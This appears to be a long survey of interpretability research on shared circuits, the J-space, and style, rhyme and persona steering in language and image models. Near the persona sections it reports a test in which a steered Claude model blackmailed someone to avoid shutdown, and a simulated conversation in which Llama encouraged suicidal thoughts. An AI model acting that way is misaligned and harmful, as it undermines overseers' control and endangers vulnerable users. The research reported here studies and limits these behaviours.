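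*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, October 2026) makes a more controlled comparison by varying the task and its wording separately, in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were fairly similar, but the models used a different circuit when they only had to write "2 * 1 + 3" out in words. The circuits therefore depend more on the task than on the symbols the model reads. Arithmetic circuits also overlapped little with circuits for grammar and word meaning, and worked badly when substituted for them.

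The team then chose an arithmetic task and a language task that might share a circuit because both involve nested structure. The arithmetic task was to identify which part of an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. The language task was to identify the head word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence, such as "students" in "many students study". Neither task's circuit worked well on the other task.

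The circuit for calculating didn't fully work for deciding what to calculate first, either. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models don't handle the order of operations as a separate step. The models' method, like Haiku's for addition, may differ from the one people learn at school. These results come from one attribution method and the first token of each answer. They also provide little evidence about word problems, which the models mostly got wrong.

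### Shared parts, separate connections

These studies seem to contradict each other, although all three used EAP-IG. The component-level circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* overlap heavily, while the circuits in the other two studies hardly overlap. The unit of analysis explains part of the difference. An MLP block counts as one component even though it does thousands of things, and two tasks can use the same block even if it receives information from different heads in each task. A comparison of edges treats those connections as different.

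But Hanna and colleagues also compared heads and MLP blocks directly, and most pairs of tasks still had low overlap. This may be because their circuits were large, containing about a quarter of all heads and blocks. Models have far more heads than MLP blocks, so most of the parts in a circuit that large must be heads, which vary more between tasks. MLP blocks made up a much larger share of the smaller circuits.

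The tests also measure different things, so their results can seem to conflict and both be correct. Suppose that addition needs parts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and verb agreement needs parts 1, 2, 3 and 5. Removing addition's circuit ruins verb agreement, so the circuit doesn't look specific to addition. Keeping only addition's circuit also ruins verb agreement, because part 5 is missing, so the two circuits look separate.

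Real models seem to resemble this example. Hanna and colleagues found that every task's circuit included every MLP block, and that most of the edges common to all tasks ran between MLP blocks. Leaving out the common edges made the circuits at least 50% smaller but reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. An ability such as arithmetic can therefore have its own connections while depending on blocks that almost all other abilities use. Editing a whole block to change one ability will probably affect others.

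### A part that counts down

Overlap between circuits can't show what their shared part does. Another approach is to understand one operation first, then look for where else the model uses it. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a much larger model than those above. They asked it to write sentences of a set length ending in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope".

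They used activation patching to find where the model stores the length. In one example, they stopped a 15-word sentence just before its tenth word and replaced the activations at the prompt's "-word" token, which follows the number, with those from a prompt that asked for 10 words. This sharply raised the logit of "telescope" as the next word. Patching worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 but not in later layers, so heads in layer 18 presumably read the length from that token.

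Three heads in that layer had much larger outputs than the rest. One was most active fairly early in the sentence, one around the middle and one right at the end, so together they tracked how much of the sentence was left.

Llama also counts down when the prompt doesn't state a length. After two random strings of equal length, it predicts that a third will be about as long. In one experiment with strings of 30 to 50 characters, the researchers replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end much sooner, at roughly the length of the shorter strings.

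Inside the heads, the target length and the current position lie on matching curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* found the same arrangement for line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so two companies' models seem to have learned the same mechanism. Similar geometry is weaker evidence for this than an intervention that works in both models would be.

To see how widely Llama uses the heads, Dunefsky and colleagues recorded the typical output of layer 18's attention near the end of a sentence, then searched 10,000 passages of text and 5,000 chats for similar outputs. They found them near the end of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and cells in text tables, and also in a haiku. The examples are varied, but the researchers picked them by hand, and a similar output doesn't prove that the heads are necessary there.

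### A common format for intermediate results

The J-space, which Anthropic described in July 2026, is the largest shared structure proposed so far. It is a collection of directions in the residual stream rather than a circuit. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues that many circuits use these directions to pass intermediate results to each other.

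They found the directions with a tool called the Jacobian lens. Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and later ones. A matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, gives the effect of every possible small change. It depends on the text, so the researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 texts:

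J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

The average leaves out effects specific to one context and keeps an activation's general tendency to make the model produce certain words, immediately or later.

To read an activation h at layer ℓ, the software multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps, which are the normalisation and the output matrix W_U:

lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h) )

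The result is a ranked list of tokens. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ, as if every layer used the same directions as the final layer. It works almost as well in late layers but gives less readable results in earlier ones.

At each layer ℓ, every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, given by a row of W_U J_ℓ. The J-space consists of the activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights.

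The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. If an activation contained 3 units of the spider direction and none of the ant direction, they would replace the 3 units of spider with 3 units of ant. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

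The swap would be weaker evidence if any direction related to spiders worked as well. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues computed vectors for the hidden steps without using the lens, then split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers held the J-space fixed, swapping the remainder worked 6% of the time, so most of the remainder's effect had also passed through the J-space.

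Different operations can also use the same direction. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the activations, the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It failed mostly where the original concept had been weakly present in the lens.

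The J-space works like this from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model's layers. In earlier layers the readings are mostly noise, and in later ones they show the next token. The researchers don't know whether the early layers lack such content or the lens fails to detect it.

### Suppressing the J-space

If many abilities depend on the J-space, removing its contents should damage them. At every token, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along the ten most active lens directions. They kept the directions for words the model was about to output, since removing those would only have blocked its answer. They tried three strengths of removal, each covering a different range of layers.

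Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently. Even at the highest strength, it did about as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions, on judging sentiment or grammar, and on finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, which supports the idea that the J-space carries the intermediate steps of silent reasoning.

However, scores also fell on translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia questions, to well below those of the unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The results therefore don't divide neatly into language and reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues think that a model needs the J-space to pass information to whichever operation the context calls for, but not for routine processing. They say they can't yet predict which tasks will need it.

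The model kept much more of its performance on school-level word problems when it wrote out a chain of thought than when it answered directly. The researchers think this is because the written steps hold results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

The same information can be inside or outside the J-space, depending on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text with a fixed line width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. A researcher who relied on the lens would therefore miss the counting mechanism during ordinary line-wrapping.

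### What the lens leaves out

The lens can identify only concepts with one-token names. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and an idea without a short name may not appear clearly. The list also doesn't show how its words relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could be related in several ways. Some readings make no sense to the researchers, who say the lens gives an approximate and incomplete picture of the underlying structure.

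The lens shows what is in the J-space but not what put it there, which is its main limitation for tracing a macro-circuit. However, the researchers found a set of attention heads, 1% of those in the relevant layers, that carry the J-space's contents from one token to another. In one experiment, they added a concept to the activations on the user's message and asked the model what it noticed. Switching off these heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, but changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions in ordinary text.

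The name "workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic invited Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues to assess the comparison in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels in function. The contents of the J-space are reportable, limited in number and available to many processes, and routine processing can go on without them.

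They also point out differences between the brain's workspace and the J-space. Their theory predicts brain cells with long connections that are specialised for the workspace, whereas the J-space is spread over the same units that carry everything else. The brain sustains its workspace through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. The J-space also has 25 active directions, far more than the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory.

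Anthropic's researchers ran further tests while the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache were writing. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any one time, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache had also asked whether content enters the J-space all at once, as their theory predicts. To test this, the researchers gave the model a blend of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 the activations settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and colleagues still think this sudden entry has not been fully demonstrated.

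The parallel is about what these representations do, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Their main experiments used Anthropic's closed models. In another part of the external commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

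## How is the style of a text traced and controlled?

"Style" can mean at least three properties of a text. Surface form covers formality, word choice and sentence length. Formal constraints are rules such as rhyme and metre. Persona is the tone and character of the speaker, for example a cheerful assistant or a gloomy poet. Each needs its own measure, and researchers understand some of the mechanisms much better than others.

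Most work on surface form and persona has produced steering vectors, which can control a style without showing how the model produces it when nobody intervenes.

### Formality and word choice

Researchers usually score surface form with a classifier trained to recognise the target style. Nonsense full of formal words could score highly for formality, so they also check that the output keeps the original meaning and reads fluently. A common measure of fluency is perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder for another language model to predict.

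One early approach was to look for single neurons. Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, ran Llama 3 8B on texts in two opposing styles, listed the MLP neurons that were most active on each, and discarded every neuron on both lists. The last step matters because the lists can overlap heavily, by almost 95% for Democratic and Republican texts with an existing selection method.

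When Llama had to make polite text impolite, switching off the "polite" neurons raised its success rate from 14.8% to 19.4%. Switching off the "impolite" neurons instead lowered it to 9.3%. The neurons therefore affect style in the expected direction, but only slightly. When the task was to make informal text formal, the success rate rose only from 80.0% to 80.5%. The polite-to-impolite rewrites also became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 92 to 105. Most of the neurons were in the last few layers, where they may do little more than favour one word over another.

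A neuron can respond to a style without helping to produce it. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared GPT-2 Medium's activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with those on imitations by GPT-4. Switching off 50 of the neurons that best distinguished the two made GPT-2's own prose more literary by the study's measure, raising its style score from 0.793 to 0.997, although switching off one such neuron lowered the score by 13%. The study used only three prompts, and its reported effect sizes are inconsistent, with the largest given as 1.4 in the abstract and 3.12 in a table. The result is therefore more an illustration than strong evidence that finding neurons active on Melville isn't enough to identify a circuit for writing like him.

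Researchers have partly explained how a model might recognise a style, but not yet how it goes on to write in that style. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found that some first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small spread their attention widely and build a rough summary of the surrounding text. Later MLPs use this summary to detect broad properties of the context. Gibson gives writing style as an example of the properties that motivated the work.

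### Imitating an author

An author's style combines many surface features, so it is a harder target than formality. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, tried to steer two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters towards the style of a short sample. They had a model paraphrase the sample while reversing one aspect of its style, such as tone or figurative language. If h(y) is the average activation over a text y, the vector for aspect d is

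s_d = average over k of [ h(sample) − h(paraphrase k with d reversed) ]

with four paraphrases per aspect. The vectors for different aspects turned out to have a large part in common, plus smaller parts that often pointed in conflicting directions. Averaging the vectors keeps the common part but cancels some of the rest. For example, suppose two aspects have the vectors (3, 2) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0.5), so most of the second component is gone. If each entry instead counts in proportion to its size, the second component becomes

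(2/3) · 2 + (1/3) · (−1) = 1

Tran and colleagues used this kind of weighting and added a second weight favouring vectors that agree with the others. Their method matched the target authors' styles better than two single-direction methods on both Reddit and Twitter posts. Asking a model to imitate the sample also scored well, but largely because the model copied the sample's wording, so a high similarity score can reflect copying rather than style.

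A result from October 2026 makes it doubtful that the common part is an author's "style direction". *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compared manually constructed vectors with vectors predicted by a trained network. Both gave similar style accuracy, but their average cosine similarity was between −0.03 and −0.05 in the three layers compared, about what one would expect of unrelated vectors in a space with 2,560 dimensions. The manual vectors also concentrated their effect in a few dimensions, while the predicted ones spread it over many.

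At least two very different steering vectors can therefore make a model produce text that a classifier attributes to the right author. They may change different aspects of the style, or affect the same later mechanism by different routes. Either way, a vector's success doesn't show that the model itself uses that direction.

### Sentence length

Length is the surface property with the clearest circuit, probably because it can be measured exactly and has a definite end point. Dunefsky and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B almost always hit targets of fewer than 11 words. With a target of 24 words, its median error was still less than four words. The three attention heads that count down to the end all use the same keys, so they compare the current position with the same stored target.

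The keys for a sentence of a stated number of words also resembled those for strings of a matching length, even when the prompt never stated the strings' length. The best-matching lengths were almost linearly related, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97. This finding is more informative than a steering vector for "longer" or "shorter" because it shows where the model stores the target length and which heads use it.

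*Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) studied summaries by Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen 2.5 models. The same highly active hidden units were involved in controlling length even after fine-tuning, so this part of the mechanism may be fairly stable.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme

Rhyme is also easy to score, since a pronouncing dictionary lists the sounds that words end with. A model could improvise, writing the line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan, choosing the last word first and writing a line that leads up to it. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise but found that it often plans.

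Haiku was asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines. Features on the word "it" activated features for its rhyme sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the candidate features promoted "rabbit" as the next word.

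To test whether the location mattered, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, one token at a time, and measured the effect on the final word. Only the intervention at the newline had an effect. This is strong evidence that, in this poem, Haiku chooses the final word before it writes the line.

The planned word also affects the words before it. In a graph for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features and had Haiku rewrite the line, it produced one with a different structure, "His hunger was a powerful habit".

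For a broader test, the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the matching word in 70% of cases, and often wrote a line in which that word made sense. One poem began with moonlight, and Haiku originally continued it with a peaceful night. After the "rabbit" intervention, it wrote that the light fell on the path of a lone white rabbit.

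The 70% figure measures how often Haiku writes towards a word that researchers supplied, not how often it plans rhymes on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, Haiku may have improvised, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

### Rhyme planning in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment on Haiku, so they have looked for the same behaviour in open models. They distinguish forward planning, in which an early representation causes a later word, from backward planning, in which that representation also shapes the words leading up to the later word. The evidence for forward planning is much stronger than the evidence for backward planning.

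In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of first lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for another rhyme. They then added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original rhyme without steering. When steered from "-ing" to "-ight", Gemma 2 9B continued "Soaring above" with "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing".

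To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. Without the first line, any preference for the original rhyme had to come from the rest of the second line. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. When the lines had been written under steering, the models favoured the new rhyme to a similar degree.

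Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reached a less positive conclusion for Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They steered features for rhyme sounds at the end of the first line. In the larger models, this produced the intended rhyme about 40% of the time, while the best model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without steering. But when they kept steering and had the model supply only the last word, it did no better with the line written under steering than with the original line, so the new line had apparently not been written to fit the new rhyme.

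The two results may differ partly because the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model when it chose the last word, so the steering could supply the rhyme regardless of the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive to a weak influence from the earlier words. Together, the studies suggest that many open models prepare somewhat for a rhyme, but few plan a whole line around it.

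In the larger Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen traced a rhyming circuit that relies mainly on information from earlier text. Features that indicate the end of a line is near make attention heads attend to the end of the first line. The heads carry rhyme features forward from there, and these features promote a rhyming word. With this mechanism, a model can produce good rhymes without choosing a word in advance. The 14-billion-parameter model did plan over shorter distances. Before "accountant", for example, features for that word helped it choose "an" over "a".

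In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) directly compared the two places where a model might keep the rhyme. They first trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a model's activations. In the largest model of each family they tested, the probes predicted the rhyme much better from the newline than from the first word of the second line. They then replaced activations at every layer with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line switched to that rhyme.

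| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the information at the newline. The other models also had it there but kept relying on the original rhyme word. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma. Since a model can hold information without using it, a probe's success is weak evidence of a plan, just as neurons active on literary text are weak evidence of a mechanism for writing it.

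Ma and Rui traced the newline effect to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Replacing activations at the newline in the best single layer switched 63% of the rhymes. Changing only the rhyme-word information that these five heads brought to the newline switched 57%. Random sets of heads had no effect. These percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of couplets.

Maar and colleagues also found that Gemma 2 9B uses the newline, and traced a later step in its circuit. They looked at points in the second line where steering changed the next word. In one example, the logit difference between the steered and original continuations rose from −2.6 to 5.48. When they turned off the steering and copied in just two heads' steered outputs, the difference was 4.61. These two heads therefore accounted for

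(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 89%

of the effect. In the four examples they analysed, the share ranged from 59% to 93%. MLPs in later layers turned the heads' output into particular words. When the model planned answers to questions instead of rhymes, a different head seemed to matter most, so the planning circuit isn't fully general.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no sign of a plan at the newline in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering features there usually made the added word the first word of the new line instead of the last. Replacing the whole residual stream at the newline with that of a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where Haiku's mechanism occurs, not as a refutation of the original finding.

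The evidence therefore supports the newline mechanism in at least two open models, but models can also rhyme in other ways. These studies don't test metre, which would require a model to control the rhythm of the whole line as well as its last word.

### Persona as a direction

Persona is harder to score than rhyme, and researchers usually have another language model grade how strongly a reply shows a trait. The standard way to find a direction is the persona-vectors method, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, describe it, the method has three steps:

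1. A language model writes five pairs of instructions that encourage or suppress a trait, and 40 questions likely to reveal it.
2. The target model answers half the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the software records its activations.
3. The researchers take the usual difference between average activations, here between replies with and without the trait, at the layer where the resulting vector works best.

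The vector depends on what differs between the two sets of replies. If the outgoing replies are also longer, the vector may partly encode length. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) instead uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the style label, and records activations at the end of the prompt. This excludes differences between the replies, but the vector captures how the model represents the instruction and may miss how it carries the instruction out.

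Feng and colleagues made vectors for the two ends of each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions from psychology. They steered with strength α and had GPT-4.1-mini grade the trait from 0 to 100:

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

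Outgoing and nervous behaviour were easy to control. The model was already so dependable that its score for that trait could increase only a little, and attempts to make it self-interested mostly failed. Feng and colleagues attribute both limits to the model's earlier training.

They also combined vectors by ordinary addition and subtraction:

h becomes h + α₁ v_outgoing + α₂ v_compassionate

With both strengths positive, the model scored high on extraversion and agreeableness. With α₂ negative, it stayed extraverted but became less agreeable. On PersonalityBench, an existing test of personality control, this kind of steering averaged 9.60 without changing any weights, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning.

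The arithmetic works best when the directions are nearly perpendicular, but some of them are not. The "nervous" and "careless" vectors had a positive cosine similarity, possibly because texts often describe anxious people as distracted or clumsy. With a hypothetical similarity of 0.3, adding two units of "nervous" would also move the activation 0.6 units along "careless". Feng and colleagues say such side effects are predictable, but a user who asks only for nervousness may still get some carelessness.

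### The Assistant Axis

Most chat models have a default persona, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how that persona relates to others in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 replies. They discarded replies that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations on the rest.

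They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The first direction was very similar in all three models, with a correlation above 0.92 between any two. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, and roles such as bard and ghost were at the other. The default assistant was close to the evaluator and consultant end.

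Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly as

axis = average activation as the default assistant − average of the role vectors

Steering the models slightly away from the assistant persona made them more willing to adopt another identity. Steering them further tended to produce a mystical or theatrical style, whatever role the prompt asked for.

Models can also drift along the axis without steering, especially when users are in emotional distress or press a model to reflect on its own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user, Llama drifted and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The team limited this drift with activation capping, which changes the activation only when it leaves its normal range along the axis. This reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable.

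The axis seems to exist before a model learns to be an assistant. When the researchers ran the base version of Gemma on the chat version's replies, they found nearly the same main directions. Later training may therefore move the model to one end of a range of characters it has already learned from human writing. On ordinary chat replies, however, the directions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and the rest probably reflects content and sentence structure.

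### From a direction to a circuit

These persona vectors don't show how an instruction to play a role changes an answer. A short case study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2025) traced one example. The researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. When told it was a graduate student, or given no persona, it answered correctly.

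The attribution graph shows how the persona interferes. The words "preschool student" activated features for children of that age, which activated features for a child speaking and for the assistant playing a role. These strengthened features for "I don't know". A feature for difficult problems also contributed. It was inactive when Haiku was asked for the square root of 25, which it answered even when playing a preschooler. Activating the feature on that question made a refusal more likely.

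The child-speaking feature in the graph also works as a steering direction. When the researchers steered with it at three times its usual strength and asked Haiku its age, Haiku said it was five. So for this direction, they know what normally activates it, what it affects, and what happens when they add it. The graph covers a single prompt and explains the refusal better than the childish tone, but it provides evidence that steering alone can't.

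Later parts of the circuit can also help predict which features will work for steering. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) described two features that were both active on the word "green" and promoted similar words. The first connected to later features for naming colours, and the second to features for writing colours as computer codes. When the model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed its answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. When the model had to give the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed its answer to the code for blue.

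They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which could change the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to work. The score was

(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. With only texts that activated the features, Opus scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the words that each feature promotes directly gave 0.446, while adding its downstream connections instead gave 0.381. With all three, the score was 0.355. The connections clearly helped, but they were far from enough to pick the right feature reliably.

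The researchers also used this approach to study character. They tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a fictional scenario in which an assistant could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others were about discussing it. That feature was also the only one that made the model commit blackmail when strengthened.

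Researchers may also be able to predict side effects before steering. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) used simple statistics about a feature to forecast how consistent its effect would be across contexts and how much it would disturb other features. The forecasts were informative, but the best statistics varied between models and dictionaries, so researchers would probably need to work out a new prediction rule for each model.

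## How is the style of an image traced and controlled?

An image's style includes its palette, brushwork, texture and lighting. As with text, a human judge or another model usually has to score it. Image style is harder to trace than text style, partly because a feature's role can change from one denoising step to the next. The model also processes the prompt and the picture separately, so a style named in the prompt can affect the picture only after information about it passes from one process to the other.

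Attention layers carry information from the prompt to the image. Older models such as Stable Diffusion use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then expands it again. Its cross-attention layers let each region of the image attend to the words of the prompt. Newer models often use a transformer instead. In FLUX.1, a 2024 family of models from Black Forest Labs, text and image begin with separate residual streams, and joint attention moves information between them in both directions.

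### Which layers carry an artist's style?

Early researchers looked for the layers through which a style enters the image. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. For example, most layers might receive "A house in the style of Van Gogh", while the chosen ones receive a prompt that asks only for a painting. If the Van Gogh look disappeared, the chosen layers controlled it. The researchers tried every run of adjacent layers and kept the shortest one that removed the style.

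In SDXL, a 2023 model with 70 cross-attention layers, three layers were enough to control style. Five people compared 132 pairs of images from several models and saw the intended change in style, object or fact about 93% of the time. But in another model, DeepFloyd, the important layers varied from prompt to prompt.

The team also switched off individual units within the controlling layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, choosing those whose activity differed most between prompts with and without an artist's name. Switching off up to 100 of 1,280 units removed styles, but image quality fell as the number grew, probably because the same units also carry other information.

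Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, developed a faster method for transformers. It measures how much the words that name a style add to the image in each block. For word j and image position i, the contribution is

cᵢⱼ = ‖ Σₕ Aʰᵢⱼ · Oₕ Vₕ xⱼ ‖

The sum adds what every attention head h moves from the word to that position, and the bars give the length of the resulting vector. The researchers averaged this length over positions, prompts and random seeds, then ranked the blocks by the average. To check the ranking, they gave the top K blocks a neutral prompt and measured how much of the style remained.

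In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, four blocks were enough to remove the style of about 80% of the artists. Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. Abstract, simple styles seemed to need fewer blocks than detailed ones, but this rests mainly on GPT-4o's reading of lists of artists. When the researchers trained PixArt-α to forget a style, changing only five blocks chosen by the ranking worked about as well as changing all 28. It also did less damage to other styles and used about 30% less memory.

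A large contribution is not necessarily an important one, however. In one test, the six top-ranked blocks lowered the style score by 0.070. Trying every run of six adjacent blocks found one that lowered it by 0.081, but this took about 28 times as much computation. The ranking is therefore a good shortcut, but it does not always find the best set.

Localisation also shows only where information about Van Gogh enters the image, not what the model does with it. A block might add swirling strokes, a yellow and blue palette, or a general signal that later blocks turn into both. Neither study examines the denoising steps separately.

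### When do composition and style settle?

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied timing in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, by training separate sparse autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step process. Each autoencoder decomposed what a cross-attention block adds at a single position in the image, using at most 10 or 20 of its 5,120 features. The researchers labeled the features by using image-recognition software to find which objects in the finished pictures lay where a feature had been active. Some features were active almost evenly across the picture, and the researchers think these represent style or setting.

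The layout appears early. Features from the first step predicted roughly where the objects in the prompt would end up, even though the model's estimate of the finished picture still showed nothing recognisable. The predicted and actual regions overlapped with a score of about 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match.

To move an object, the researchers then strengthened its features in one quarter of the image and suppressed them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a single feature's direction at every position. They used features for a cartoon look, for paintings, and for sea and sand.

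| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edits that succeeded | Average gain in style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 |

By chance, an object would be in the chosen quarter 25% of the time. The success rates for style are generous because any gain in the style score counted as a success. The size of the gain distinguishes the stages better. Early style edits mostly rearranged the picture, and late ones changed only minor textures.

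The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers chose the style features from the middle stage, then looked for features with similar object labels at the other stages, so early style edits may have failed partly because the features were a poor match. The edits that moved objects were also ten times stronger in the early stage than in the middle one. Still, there is fairly good evidence that this model determines composition before style.

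### Tracing features through two streams

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapted attribution graphs to image models to find out which earlier features activate a feature such as watercolour. The main model studied was FLUX.1 schnell, which makes an image in four steps. It has 19 blocks with separate text and image streams, followed by 38 that process the two together. The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks, and each transcoder had 49,152 features.

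An MLP has the same weights at every denoising step, but its typical inputs change as the noise clears. The transcoder therefore adjusts its input x to the step t before it looks for features:

x′ = x ⊙ (1 + s(t)) + b(t)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and a small trained network supplies s and b. The rest works much like a transcoder for a language model. The researchers tested the adjustment by s and b in two layers, where it made little difference to the image stream but a large one to the text stream. Without it, the text transcoder in one layer had about twice the error, and the one in the other layer needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features for a similar error.

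As in language models, the researchers fix the attention weights and add the transcoders' errors back, so that the contributions to a target feature add up. The contribution of a source feature is

influence = z · (g ⊙ γ)ᵀ d

Here z is the source's activation and d is the vector it writes. FLUX multiplies every MLP output by a gate γ, which depends on the denoising step, before adding it to the stream. The gradient g gives the effect on the target's input of a small change in the stream just after the source's block. With invented two-dimensional values, let z = 3, d = (0.6, 0.8), γ = (0.5, 1) and g = (2, −0.5). Then g ⊙ γ = (1, −0.5), and the influence is

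3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6

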